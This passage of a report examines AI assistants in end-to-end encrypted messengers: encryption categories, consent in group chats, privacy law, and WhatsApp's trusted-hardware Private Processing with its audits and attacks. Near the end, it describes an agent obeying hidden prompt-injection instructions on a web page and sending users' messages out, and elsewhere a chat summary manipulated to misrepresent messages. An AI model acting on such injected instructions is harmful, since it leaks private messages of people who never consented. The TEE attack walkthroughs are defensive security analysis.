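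- *End-to-end encrypted content* is whatever the provider has indicated, openly or by implication, that it protects in this way, plus every derivative. A derivative is anything mathematically correlated with the content, apart from its length.
- A *shared model* is one that several people may query, or that learns from several people's queries. For a given message, a model is shared if anyone besides the sender and recipients may use it.

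Whether a company is a third party depends on the message. If Ana asks a cloud assistant about tomorrow's weather, she has addressed the question to the assistant, so the company running it isn't a third party. If she asks it to summarize Ben's recent messages to her, the company is a third party to those messages, because Ben addressed them to Ana.

Which content counts as protected depends on what the provider has told its users. If a company calls its messenger end-to-end encrypted without further detail, Knodel and colleagues take the claim to cover text, pictures, voice messages and everything else people send each other, but not the record of who wrote to whom. The company therefore commits itself to protecting more than it would if it specified what it encrypts.

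### From strict encryption to none

Knodel and colleagues use these terms to sort apps into five categories.

| Category | Condition | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict | No third party sees or uses any protected content, whatever the settings | No major app |
| 2. Current practice | Third parties get content only through small, common conveniences, and each user can turn these off | Signal, WhatsApp |
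| 3. Opt-out | The app can protect as well as category 2, but protection is off by default or users can turn it off | Zoom |
| 4. Options available | Encryption covers some features or chats, and no setting extends it to everything | Telegram |
| 5. None | The app doesn't offer end-to-end encryption | Apps that encrypt only the connection to the server |

Signal doesn't qualify for the strictest category because its link previews need a third party to process the link. It qualifies for the second category because users can switch previews off. Knodel and colleagues call such conveniences "caveat features" and allow them only if they give third parties a strictly limited amount of content.

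WhatsApp's caveat feature is its backup, which isn't end-to-end encrypted unless the user chooses that option. This fits awkwardly with Knodel and colleagues' statement that a feature exposing most of the content wouldn't count as strictly limited, since an ordinary backup may hold years of messages. The second category also requires only that users can turn such features off for themselves. Ana can stop her own backups but not Ben's, so even a well-rated app can leave her messages exposed through his settings.

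An AI assistant inside a messenger isn't a caveat feature, because it may process a lot of content. If the assistant preserves encryption, the app keeps its category. Otherwise the app drops to category 3 if the assistant is off by default or users can turn it off for the whole app, to category 4 if it is on by default and users can turn it off only in individual chats, and to category 5 if they can't turn it off. According to EFF, WhatsApp has an opt-in feature that summarizes a chat by sending its text through Meta's servers. Meta says it can't view the messages there, but Knodel and colleagues don't accept trusted hardware on a server as equivalent to encryption. Under their rule, the feature would put WhatsApp in category 3, the same category as Zoom.

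These categories are based on an app's own features. Siri AI and Gemini aren't part of Signal, so Signal stays in category 2 even on a phone whose assistant reads every chat. The rating is useful for judging a messaging company, but Ana can't tell from it whether her message will stay private on Ben's phone.

### Four recommendations

From this analysis, Knodel and colleagues derived four recommendations:

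1. Training: nobody should train shared models on end-to-end encrypted content.
2. Processing: AI features should handle such content on the user's own device where possible. If a server does the work, no third party may be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the content may serve only that user's requests.
3. Disclosure: a messaging provider shouldn't claim without qualification to offer end-to-end encryption if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation.
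4. Consent: AI assistants in encrypted apps should generally stay off until the user opts in.

The recommendation on training allows no exceptions, because models sometimes reproduce passages they learned from, so a model could reveal Ana's message when answering a stranger's question. Developers can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which limits how much any single item in the training data can influence the model. The parameter *ε* sets that limit. To match the guarantee of encryption, *ε* would have to be 0, but then the model would learn nothing from the messages and training on them would be pointless.

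For processing on servers, only fully homomorphic encryption would clearly meet the standard, because the server would compute on the messages without decrypting them. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, which develops the technique, that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word. At anything near that price, following the second recommendation means processing messages on the phone.

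Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple offered before Siri AI, met some of these recommendations and failed others. Its on-device models met the recommendations on training and processing. Apple originally left the features off by default, as the fourth recommendation requires, but switched them on by default in iOS 18.3. The optional link to ChatGPT was off by default, and Siri normally asked before sending anything to it. But agreeing undid the encryption, because the content went to OpenAI, which could train on it if the user had logged in to an account with the training setting left on.

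### Testing the definitions

A summary of a group chat made on Ben's phone is the easy case for confidentiality, because the work is endpoint-local and no third party learns anything. The summary may still compromise integrity, the guarantee that a message reaches the recipient as the sender wrote it. Knodel and colleagues imagine a chat in which Alice has been away and Eve tricks the AI feature into misrepresenting Bob's messages in the summary that Alice reads. They leave open whether this would break the guarantee. Alice can still check Bob's original messages in the chat, whereas nobody can take back a leaked message.

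Suppose a company's server makes the same summary, word for word. Ben sees no difference on his screen. But the server has received the messages, and the summary is itself a derivative of them, so the company now has two kinds of content it shouldn't have. If the server handles the messages as plaintext, the feature is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. (Whether special hardware on the server could rescue it is a separate dispute.)

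Suppose Ben pastes Ana's messages into a chatbot himself. The chatbot's maker, a third party, gets the plaintext, as in the previous case. Yet Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, say that pasting isn't strictly a violation of end-to-end encryption, though it may violate the norms of the conversation. The longer paper by Knodel and colleagues gives two reasons for judging an assistant inside the messenger more harshly. The messaging company has promised not to process users' messages, so its own assistant would break that promise. A built-in assistant also makes disclosure routine, and the company encourages people to use it.

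An OS-level agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. When Gemini reads a Signal chat on Ben's phone, Signal hasn't broken its promise, because Google built the agent. The only remaining objection is that disclosure becomes routine. Ben's role is also less clear than when he pastes a chat, because he asked the agent to find a restaurant's address and the agent selected which of Ana's messages to read.

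The definitions are less clear when someone links an agent to a messaging account as an extra device, as the operator of the exposed Clawdbot panel had apparently set out to do with Signal. An endpoint includes every device the user has authenticated. If Ben links his own laptop and runs both the agent and its model there, the agent is plainly part of his end. If he links a rented server, it might also be part of his endpoint because he has authenticated it, but nothing it does is endpoint-local because it isn't his physical device. Knodel and colleagues largely set aside the problem of identifying endpoints. The stricter reading, which excludes the server, seems better because a machine that a hosting company controls gives Ana little of what she expects from an end, even if Ben logged it in.

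Suppose Ana tells Ben that she may leave her job, and his agent saves a note about it in its long-term memory. The note is a derivative of her message. Storing it on a company's server would conflict with the view of Knodel and colleagues that answering a request should be stateless, meaning that nothing from the request remains afterwards. If a service does keep such data for each user, they want that data to meet the same conditions as the messages themselves. But the definitions allow the note on Ben's phone, and they set no limit on how long he can keep it.

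That is a serious gap if Ana had set her message to disappear after a week. Her messenger deletes the message from both phones, but it can't delete a note that another program has made. The note also weakens forward secrecy in practice. A thief who steals today's keys still can't decrypt last month's traffic, but one who steals the agent's memory can read the note without decrypting that traffic. Ben could always have photographed the screen, but only if he wanted a record, and here nobody decided to keep one.

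### A guarantee and a promise

Matthew Green's view that encryption ends at delivery, discussed earlier, would make most of these cases simpler. In his account, the plaintext is available on the participants' devices and to anyone the participants or their devices share it with. On this view, when an agent uploads a chat, a device is sharing it. The encryption has worked as intended, and any complaint has to be about something else, such as what a company told its users.

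Knodel and colleagues agree about the technology. They compare encryption to a letter in a secret code, which the friend who decodes it can show to other people however good the code is. They then ask why anyone should bother with encryption if a phone could secretly send the company a copy of every message. They answer that encryption is useful when a company has decided it doesn't want to be able to read messages. The company may want to attract customers, limit the damage from a break-in or avoid the cost of complying with legal demands. It also has a reason to keep its word because experts examine popular messengers closely and would probably notice secret copying.

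So the technical guarantee protects users in practice only if it comes with a promise about what happens at the ends. Green's narrow usage is better for describing what the encryption does, and the broader standard of Knodel and colleagues for judging an advertisement.

WhatsApp's wording shows how easily users could misunderstand such a promise. In November 2024, people who opened a chat with Meta AI for the first time saw a screen saying that personal messages are never sent to Meta and stay end-to-end encrypted. Meta presumably meant messages to other people, but a user might well think the promise also covered questions to Meta AI, which Meta does receive. Knodel and colleagues wanted the screen to say plainly that the conversation would go to Meta and shouldn't include sensitive information.

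In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption for its video calls without providing it for all of them, and in a settlement it agreed to stop misrepresenting its encryption and to set up a security program. An older case, closer to the problem with agents, involved a mortgage company that told customers it encrypted the data it collected, but did so only in transit and not after receiving it. That company also settled.

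From such cases, Knodel and colleagues conclude that an app marketed as end-to-end encrypted must use the encryption at every stage of processing the relevant data, turn it on by default and meet industry standards. A footnote reading "except when AI features are used" wouldn't satisfy their recommendation, because few people read footnotes. But the FTC chooses which cases to pursue, so a misleading company may face no consequences. State attorneys general often have similar powers.

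These precedents concern companies that misdescribe their own products. With an OS-level agent, Signal promises Ana that her chat with Ben will stay between them, while Apple or Google makes the agent. Apple or Google could be in legal trouble if it misdescribed what its agent does with messages, but it never made Ana that promise about her Signal chat.

### The other people in the chat

If Ben switches off Signal's protection against screen capture, he may expose Ana's messages as well as his own. Whittaker warned of this risk when Signal introduced the protection on phones. Ben alone makes the choice, but it affects everyone who writes to him. The ACLU of Oregon, a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, makes the same point about AI services inside messengers, saying that everyone in the chat has to decide to avoid the leak.

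Ben may not know that he has made a choice. According to CircleID, Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default in July 2025, and many users learned of it only from an email. EFF found that Gemini still couldn't read the text of chats in secure messengers by default. But people who don't know what their assistant is connected to can hardly warn their friends about it.

The chance that an agent reads a chat grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose that one person in ten has an agent that reads their chats, and that agents are spread at random. When Ana writes to one friend, the chance that the friend's agent reads the message is 10%. In a group with eight other people, the chance that at least one of them has an agent is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. With nineteen others, it is 86%. Friends often use the same products, so agents would cluster in some groups and be rarer in others.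 Even so, someone who refuses every agent on their own phone gets little protection in a large chat.

The obvious objection to asking the group for consent is that recipients have always been free to share what they receive. Ana chose to trust Ben with her messages. Nobody thinks he needs her permission to forward one to his sister, and no technology could make him ask for it. If his agent is just another way for him to use what he has received, it seems strange to give Ana a veto over it.

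Knodel and colleagues see a limit to this reply in their own example of the coded letter. The friend has to deliberately show the letter to someone, whereas a company can set up phones to send out copies without their owners doing anything. Automatic copying can happen on a much larger scale, because people who share messages by hand share only a few, usually for a reason. It also makes it harder for senders to predict where their messages will go. Ana can guess whom Ben might tell and write accordingly, but she can't guess what his assistant will fetch next spring or which company will process it.

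In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. Knodel and colleagues give the example of a child diagnosed with ADHD. It would be a severe breach of privacy for a private psychiatrist to tell the child's teacher, but the family might expect a psychiatrist who worked for the school to do so. Similarly, Ana might not mind Ben's agent reading her message on his phone to find an address, but she might object to a company keeping a profile of her. The argument for group consent is therefore strong for agents that copy chats unasked, store information from them or send it to a server, but much weaker for an agent that reads one message on the phone and keeps nothing from it.

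### What joining a chat consents to

In video meetings, AI note-takers customarily announce themselves, and people who stay count as having agreed. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes an agent that listens to Zoom discussions and speaks up in them, adopts the same rule. The agent can also raise a virtual hand, so that the group decides each time whether to let it speak. This gives people control over interruptions, but the agent has already heard the conversation by the time it raises its hand.

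Treating silence as consent works tolerably well for an hour-long meeting, but it is much less fair in a family chat. The chat may be eight years old when someone adds an agent, and it can hold messages that people wrote before agents existed. Leaving the chat wouldn't withdraw a member's old messages, and it would cut that member off from the family's news.

Agents that join under their own name are at least visible. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) recounts how its first author added Liv, a personalized agent, to group chats, sometimes after asking each member and sometimes without asking. Under Knodel and colleagues' definitions, people who then write to the group are arguably addressing Liv too, which would make it an intended recipient. But members who agreed to Liv's presence did not necessarily agree to how it processes the chat. Every message and photo could be stored in memory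 files that belonged to a single member. One person tried to get Liv to leak gossip and trusted it because it refused. People test new acquaintances this way, but the test doesn't show what the agent has saved or who can open the files.

OpenAI avoided this problem when it brought ChatGPT into group chats in 2025. ChatGPT doesn't use a member's personal memory there or create new memories from the conversation, so members can judge it mostly by what they see it do in the chat. OpenAI still receives the messages.

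Such protections for other people remain uncommon. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on people affected by somebody else's assistant, found that the consent measures researchers have built mainly control what an assistant captures or passes on. One system for shared virtual spaces crops camera images and asks for confirmation before uploading them. Tools to help people notice that another person's assistant exposes them, and negotiate about it, are still mostly planned for future work.

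### Whose consent the law requires

In law, one person normally can't consent for another without recognized authority to represent them, as parents have for a young child. So Ben's tap on "Allow" can't count as Ana's consent. The agent may still be acting legally, because the law often doesn't require her consent.

The United States has no general federal data protection law. Companies mostly rely on notice and choice, which means they publish their terms and customers who dislike them can go elsewhere. American courts often treat continued use of an app as agreement to its terms. Ana doesn't use Ben's agent, so she never receives the notice and can't refuse the terms by quitting. Some states are stricter. Colorado, for instance, requires opt-in consent for processing sensitive data.

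When a company relies on consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. Consent is one of six grounds on which a company may process personal data. Another is the company's "legitimate interest", provided that people's fundamental rights don't outweigh it. A company whose agent reads Ana's messages on Ben's behalf might rely on this ground, but it would have to show that the processing was necessary and in line with what Ana could reasonably expect in a private chat.

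The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on confidential communications, may fit the problem better. It requires prior consent for surveillance of private communications and for access to information stored on a user's device. The EU wrote it with traditional telephone companies in mind, and Knodel and colleagues thought it wasn't completely clear whether it covers services such as WhatsApp. A proposed replacement would have explicitly covered them, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, had argued that exceptions to any such law mustn't permit systematic monitoring of messages or let providers get around encryption.

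When Knodel and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025, no legal proceeding had dealt with AI processing of end-to-end encrypted messages. In a talk about the paper, they said that individual consent is legally valid but does not account for group settings, among other things.

Several scholars would rather put duties on companies than ask more people for consent. Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi argue that if information concerns a group, the separate consent of its members is meaningless. Daniel Solove calls most privacy consent "murky" and would let companies rely on it only if they accept duties to be loyal to the people concerned, to respect their reasonable expectations and not to expose them to unreasonable risk. Such duties have a practical advantage for agents, because a company could owe them to Ana even though she has never been its customer. It could meet them by discarding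 her messages once Ben's errand is done, without having to find her and ask.

### Controls inside the chat

WhatsApp offers a limited form of group control through Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that applies to a whole chat. When it is on, nobody can export the chat, media doesn't download to members' phones automatically, and some Meta AI features stop working. WhatsApp began releasing the setting in April 2025 (WhatsApp, *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy*, 2025), and it is off by default.

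By default, any member can also switch it on or off, as EFF explains. In a group, an administrator can prevent this by letting only administrators change the group's settings, but administrators then decide for everyone. In a chat between two people, neither can lock the setting. If Ben turns it off, Ana sees a notice in the chat. The notice may be the most useful part, because she can stop writing or ask him why before she sends anything more.

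The setting restricts Meta's own assistant. Members can still take screenshots, and an agent elsewhere on the phone could still read the display. EFF has separately demanded that system-level AI have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. That would keep the phone's owner from being surprised, but Ben would still be deciding for Ana. For now, Knodel and Fábrega advise people to talk to their contacts before sensitive conversations and make sure nobody is inviting bots.

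A messenger could go further and show everyone in a chat when a member's agent can read it, but it often can't detect the agent. A warning based on accessibility services, which screen readers also use, could reveal to the whole group that a member is blind.

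## Processing private messages in trusted cloud hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware meant to keep a computation secret even from the owner of the machine it runs on. WhatsApp uses TEEs on Meta's servers to summarize private chats, and Apple uses similar protections for Siri AI's harder requests. If the hardware works as intended, Ben's phone can send Ana's messages to a company's server without letting the company read them. Several recent attacks and breaches have tested that assumption.

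### Why the work leaves the phone

Small language models can run on a phone, but larger ones don't fit in its memory. A model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, have to be in memory while it runs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 35 gigabytes, which is more memory than most phones have.

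In principle, fully homomorphic encryption would let a server process private messages without decrypting them. In a toy version, a phone uses a server to add 20 and 30 without revealing either number. The phone adds a secret 7 to the first and a secret 5 to the second, and sends 27 and 35. The server returns 62. The phone subtracts 12 and gets 50.

Real schemes also have to multiply, and a language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for every word or part of a word it writes. For security, these schemes mix random noise into the ciphertext, and each operation increases it. The server has to run a slow procedure repeatedly to reduce the noise before it makes the result unrecoverable. At Zama's estimate of about $5,000 per word, a 60-word summary would cost about $300,000. That estimate is at least a year and a half old, but even after a thousandfold drop in price, the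 summary would cost about $300.

TEEs avoid this overhead because the server decrypts the messages inside the protected hardware and works on plaintext. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 20, 2026) presents TEEs as a way to handle tasks that are too demanding for a phone.

### One request to WhatsApp's Private Processing

Private Processing runs its software in virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. AMD's processors encrypt each virtual machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server can't read, and Nvidia's AI chips have a matching protected mode. When a virtual machine starts, the processor also computes a short fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters that software.

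Suppose Ben has 80 unread messages in a group chat and asks WhatsApp to summarize them. Meta's white paper describes the process, as do Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review that Meta commissioned from the security company NCC Group:

1. Ben's phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta. The credential proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app, but not whose app it is.
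2. The phone fetches the public key of Meta's gateway from Fastly, an internet infrastructure company.
3. The phone encrypts its request and sends it to Fastly's relay, which removes the phone's internet address and passes the request on to the gateway.
4. The gateway checks the credential and picks a machine.
5. The TEE on that machine generates a new pair of keys. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement of which software the TEE is running. The attestation also covers the new public key and a random number that the phone sent.
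6. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, which comes with the app. It also checks that the random number is its own, that the processor's firmware is recent enough, and that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has recorded the software in a public log. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.
7. The phone and the TEE agree on a key for the session, and the phone uses it to encrypt the messages and send them.
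8. The TEE decrypts the messages and passes them over another attested connection to a model in a second TEE, which writes the summary. Another model checks whether the summary complies with Meta's standards.
9. The TEE encrypts the summary and returns it to the phone. It has no database and keeps no copy. In a longer conversation with the AI, the phone has to send the earlier messages again each time.

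The second step exists because of the audits. Meta originally distributed the gateway's keys itself, so it could have given Ben a unique key and used it to recognize his requests.

| Who | What they can learn | What they shouldn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly | The phone's internet address and the timing of the request | The messages |
| Meta's gateway | That a genuine app made a request, and which machine received it | The messages and who sent them |
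| The TEE | The messages and the names of the people who wrote them | Which account made the request |
| Cloudflare | Fingerprints of Meta's software | Anything about the request |

This separation fails if Meta and Fastly work together. It is also weaker for some newer features. Once the anonymous route has selected a TEE, these features may send data to it directly through Meta's network, which can reveal the user's internet address to Meta.

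The log makes Meta leave evidence if it writes malicious software, but can't stop Meta from writing it. Meta promises to give eligible researchers the programs that the fingerprints identify, though it keeps the models and most of their instructions private. Meta may also withhold a program, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that other companies haven't announced yet. Because Meta updates the base software weekly, researchers might sometimes get a version only after Meta has replaced it.

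### Apple, Google and others

Apple's Private Cloud Compute follows a similar plan. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a transparency log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log.

The two systems differ in how many companies the user has to trust. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips, so one company designed the phone, the server and the hardware used to verify the server. Meta buys its processors from AMD and Nvidia and relies on Fastly and Cloudflare for routing and logging. Meta's system therefore has more parts that can fail, but Meta would also need another company's help for some kinds of cheating. Meta's white paper describes Cloudflare's record as a simple log, without the mathematical structure that would let outsiders verify that nobody had changed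 old entries, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's co-founder, built Confer, a chatbot that runs its models in TEEs. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which means running a model so that its operator can't read the prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published white papers on the idea earlier, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

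### What Trail of Bits found

Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for flaws in Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants examined it in February 2025, assuming that attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, 8 of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed 4. The 8 it left unfixed were low-severity or informational.

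One of the serious flaws involved configuration files. The measurement covered the virtual machine's software but not the disk of settings that the server supplied afterward. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD setting makes a program load extra code when it starts. A Meta employee could have put that setting on the disk, along with malicious code in a file named to look like a transparency proof, the evidence that software is in the public log. The TEE would have run the code and could have leaked messages through its logs, while the attestation would still have described the approved software. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and restricts their values to letters, digits and a few harmless symbols.

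A related flaw involved the tables that list a machine's hardware for its operating system. The server's own software could have used them to describe a fake device with access to the TEE's protected memory. Meta added these tables to the measurement, so changing them now changes the fingerprint.

Another flaw would have let an attacker turn a single break-in into permanent access. The attestation originally contained nothing specific to a connection, so a server could present the same one to any number of phones. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could have exploited this:

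1. They buy an AMD processor on the open market and run Meta's genuine software on it.
2. They attack the processor's memory and extract the private key that goes with its attestation.
3. They set up an ordinary server inside Meta's network with the stolen key and the attestation.
4. Phones connect to it, accept the attestation and send their messages. The server copies them and passes them on to the real system, so users notice nothing.

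Meta fixed this by including the phone's random number in every attestation. An attestation from last month contains the wrong number, so the phone rejects it.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* states that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. That is slightly generous, because Meta only partly fixed two of the eight high-severity issues. The first was that phones accepted attestations from any genuine AMD processor, although keys from compromised processors are freely available online. Meta now publishes its processors' identities in a log, but Hess and colleagues concluded that this didn't fully establish where the processors had come from. The second is that outsiders can't rebuild the TEE's software from public source code and check that the fingerprints match. To learn what the software does,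 they have to analyze the finished program, which is much harder than reading source code.

Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days on their separate review and made 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. Before the fixes, the server could have attached extra network connections to the TEE and used them to extract data, and an attacker could have kept running an old version of the software with known flaws. The two audits are good evidence that Meta took the work seriously, but both teams examined a system that was still changing.

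### The relay attack

The random number in the attestation stops an attacker from reusing an old one, but it doesn't prove that the phone is connected to the TEE that made it. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and two colleagues analyzed this kind of design with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, reported that every design they examined, including Meta's, was vulnerable. Applied to Private Processing, the attack works like this:

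1. Ben's phone connects to an impostor and sends its random number.
2. The impostor passes the number to a genuine TEE, which generates a new pair of keys and returns an attestation covering the number and the public key.
3. The impostor obtains the TEE's private key.
4. The impostor sends the attestation to Ben's phone and uses the stolen key to complete the connection. The phone's checks succeed, and it sends the messages to the impostor.

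A better design would tie the attestation to the connection. Each encrypted connection has a secret shared only by its two ends. The phone shares one secret with the impostor, and the impostor shares a different one with the TEE. If the TEE signed a value computed from the secret it shares with the impostor, the phone would compute a different value from its own secret and reject the attestation. Trail of Bits also recommended using a value from the connection's opening exchange. Hess told Sardar that the audit hadn't used formal methods such as ProVerif, which may explain why it missed the attack.

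Meta's October 2026 white paper still describes an attestation that covers the phone's random number and the TEE's public key, but no value computed from the connection's secret. According to Sardar's analysis, this omission leaves the relay attack possible.

However, according to Meta, the attestation covers the public key as well as the random number, so an impostor would need the TEE's private key to carry out the attack. Sardar lists Meta's design as one that uses only the random number, in which case the impostor wouldn't need the private key. The TEE generates a new key pair for each connection, so the impostor would have to steal the key while the phone is waiting. Someone who can read a TEE's memory that quickly can probably read the messages there too. The relay would be most useful to an attacker who could get only the key, perhaps through a programming error. Bakos Lang and colleagues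 had pointed out that the virtual machine stored this key unencrypted.

News reports linked the flaw to WhatsApp through its catalog number, CVE-2026-33697. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-33697* shows that this entry covers a different system, Cocos AI, and that the attacker must first extract the private key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same number to Meta's system. Its timeline, which runs to early September 2026, records acknowledgements from Cocos AI and two other developers, but none from Meta. One of those developers, Privasys, has since switched to performing attestation once the connection is established, as Sardar and colleagues recommend.

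Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the flaw affects only one way of linking attestation to a network connection, not TEEs in general. Anjuna sells a product that it says already has the fix, but the technical point is fair. Meta could change that link without replacing any hardware.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

Physical attacks are harder to fix. AMD doesn't claim that its TEEs withstand advanced tampering with the hardware. This is a particular problem for Private Processing, which is supposed to keep messages private from the company that owns the servers.

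TEE.fail, an attack from 2025, requires control of the server's kernel and a small, cheap device placed between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* reports that the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. An outsider would struggle to do this in a guarded data center, but some of the operator's employees might have the necessary access.

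Two months earlier, Bakos Lang and colleagues had judged hardware attacks on Private Processing infeasible as long as the public log included the identity of each processor. TEE.fail makes that judgment look optimistic, but the log still helps. If phones reject processors that aren't on Meta's list, attackers have to tamper with a machine that Meta has enrolled, rather than buy a processor, break it at home and use its keys.

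Random routing also makes it hard to attack a chosen person. If an attacker controls one of 1,000 machines, a single request from Ben has a 0.1% chance of reaching it. But if Ben makes 100 requests, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 10%. The messages contain the names of the people in the chat, so the attacker may well recognize whose messages they are.

Meta acknowledges other physical weaknesses in its white paper. The memory on its Nvidia chips is unencrypted, as are the connections between those chips when a model needs several of them. Meta points out that these connections are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping them. This is more reassuring about a curious technician than about an intelligence agency, which might be able to build its own equipment.

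ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers TEEs useful as an additional layer of protection but "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises people who face that threat not to use shared servers from a provider they can't trust.

### Two breaches in November 2026

In November 2026, attackers breached two smaller companies that sell private inference, Phala and NEAR AI. Neither breach required defeating a TEE.

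The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to various AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that distributes prompts among providers, later disconnected three providers. Phala was apparently one, although it offers inference only in TEEs. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. An open-source developer had previously reported similar problems with Phala's use of bypass modes.

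Miller writes that the TEE should have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly. Attestation is meant to reveal such mistakes, but only works if someone checks it before sending a prompt. WhatsApp's app does this automatically, but a person who reaches a provider through several other services may not know whether anyone checks.

The TEE at NEAR AI worked, but the software inside it was at fault. The company ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program. SGLang has an administrative function that can turn incoming data into running code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got a request past a second piece of faulty software, reached an administrative function and ran malicious code.

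An attestation can't reveal this kind of flaw, because the server was running exactly the software that NEAR AI had published. Publishing software for inspection is valuable, but it helps users only if skilled people inspect it and spot the problem in time. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July and noted in August that the administrative functions had no password, but it missed that one of these functions could run code and that outsiders could reach it. Miller, a volunteer reviewer of such systems, had himself missed a separate flaw in the encryption that the AI service Venice offers. That flaw also went unnoticed in three other volunteer reviews.

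Both breaches involved ordinary mistakes in configuration and code, the same kinds that Trail of Bits had found in Meta's system before launch. But they are weak evidence about WhatsApp's hardware, and we can't infer from them how often larger companies' TEEs fail, because Meta and Apple have far more staff for this work than Phala or NEAR AI.

### Whether a TEE can be an end

If the TEE counts as part of Ben's end of the conversation, a summary made there is compatible with end-to-end encryption. Meta's wording leaves unclear whether it does. Its white paper describes data as "encrypted end-to-end between the client and the Private Processing application", which treats the TEE as an end. Elsewhere it presents the system as an option for tasks where end-to-end encryption isn't possible, and acknowledges that the system depends on different technology with different guarantees.

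Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can make private AI features possible, "but only with rigorous attention to implementation details". This doesn't make a TEE one of the ends in end-to-end encryption, because a system can protect messages well without being one. Bakos Lang and colleagues were more explicit that users still have to trust Meta not to put malicious behavior into software that isn't open source, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

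Supporters can reply that WhatsApp's users already trust Meta in much the same way. Meta writes the app that decrypts their messages, and its source code isn't public. If a malicious update to the app could reveal everything anyway, it seems odd to reject a TEE for requiring trust in Meta's software. Supporters can also point out that Signal uses TEEs to show people which of their contacts have the app without revealing their address books to Signal, a use that Unmitigated Risk mentions with approval.

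The comparison with the app is weak because Meta has physical control of the TEE. Its employees could tamper with the hardware in its own building, where outsiders can't inspect it, whereas Ben keeps his phone with him and researchers can examine a copy of the app on their own phones. Signal's example is also less helpful than it seems, because a failure there would expose less. If Signal's TEE failed, the company could learn who was in its users' address books, which many messengers collect routinely. If Private Processing failed, Meta could read the messages themselves, which WhatsApp promises it can't do.

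Writing for EFF in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the device than about AI features that need a company's server. They contrast those features with the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption, and question whether trusted execution environments (TEEs) solve the problem. Knodel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their definitions, which exclude even a private cloud container from the user's end.

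The ACLU of Oregon's and Signal's general objections to AI in chats also apply here. A TEE makes a leak less likely, but Ben still decides on his own whether to send Ana's messages to it, unless the group has turned on Advanced Chat Privacy. Signal's promise would depend on chipmakers and whoever runs the servers and the logs, as well as the assistant's maker.

A TEE is closer to a third party under unusually strict control than to one of the ends of an encrypted conversation. With ordinary end-to-end encryption, the company carrying the messages has no key and could find one only by solving a mathematical problem that experts consider hopeless. With a TEE, the company houses a machine that has the key, and the messages stay private as long as the hardware, the software and the checks all work. That is still much better than an ordinary server, where any employee with enough access could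 read the messages and leave no public trace. A TEE is therefore a large improvement for someone who would otherwise paste a chat into a normal chatbot, but a journalist protecting a source would do better to keep the chat on the phone.

### An agent inside the hardware

A TEE is meant to stop the server's owner from seeing the data inside, but it doesn't stop the software there from sending data out, which an agent needs to do for most errands. In the dinner errand with the hostile web page, an agent in a perfect TEE could obey the hidden instructions as readily as one on an ordinary server. It would then send the messages to the restaurant's website, even though the attestation had correctly identified the agent and its software.

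Meta's white paper plays down prompt injection because features built on Private Processing "do not share any data with anyone else". That is a good argument when the feature summarizes a chat. A malicious message could make the summary misleading, but only Ben receives the summary.

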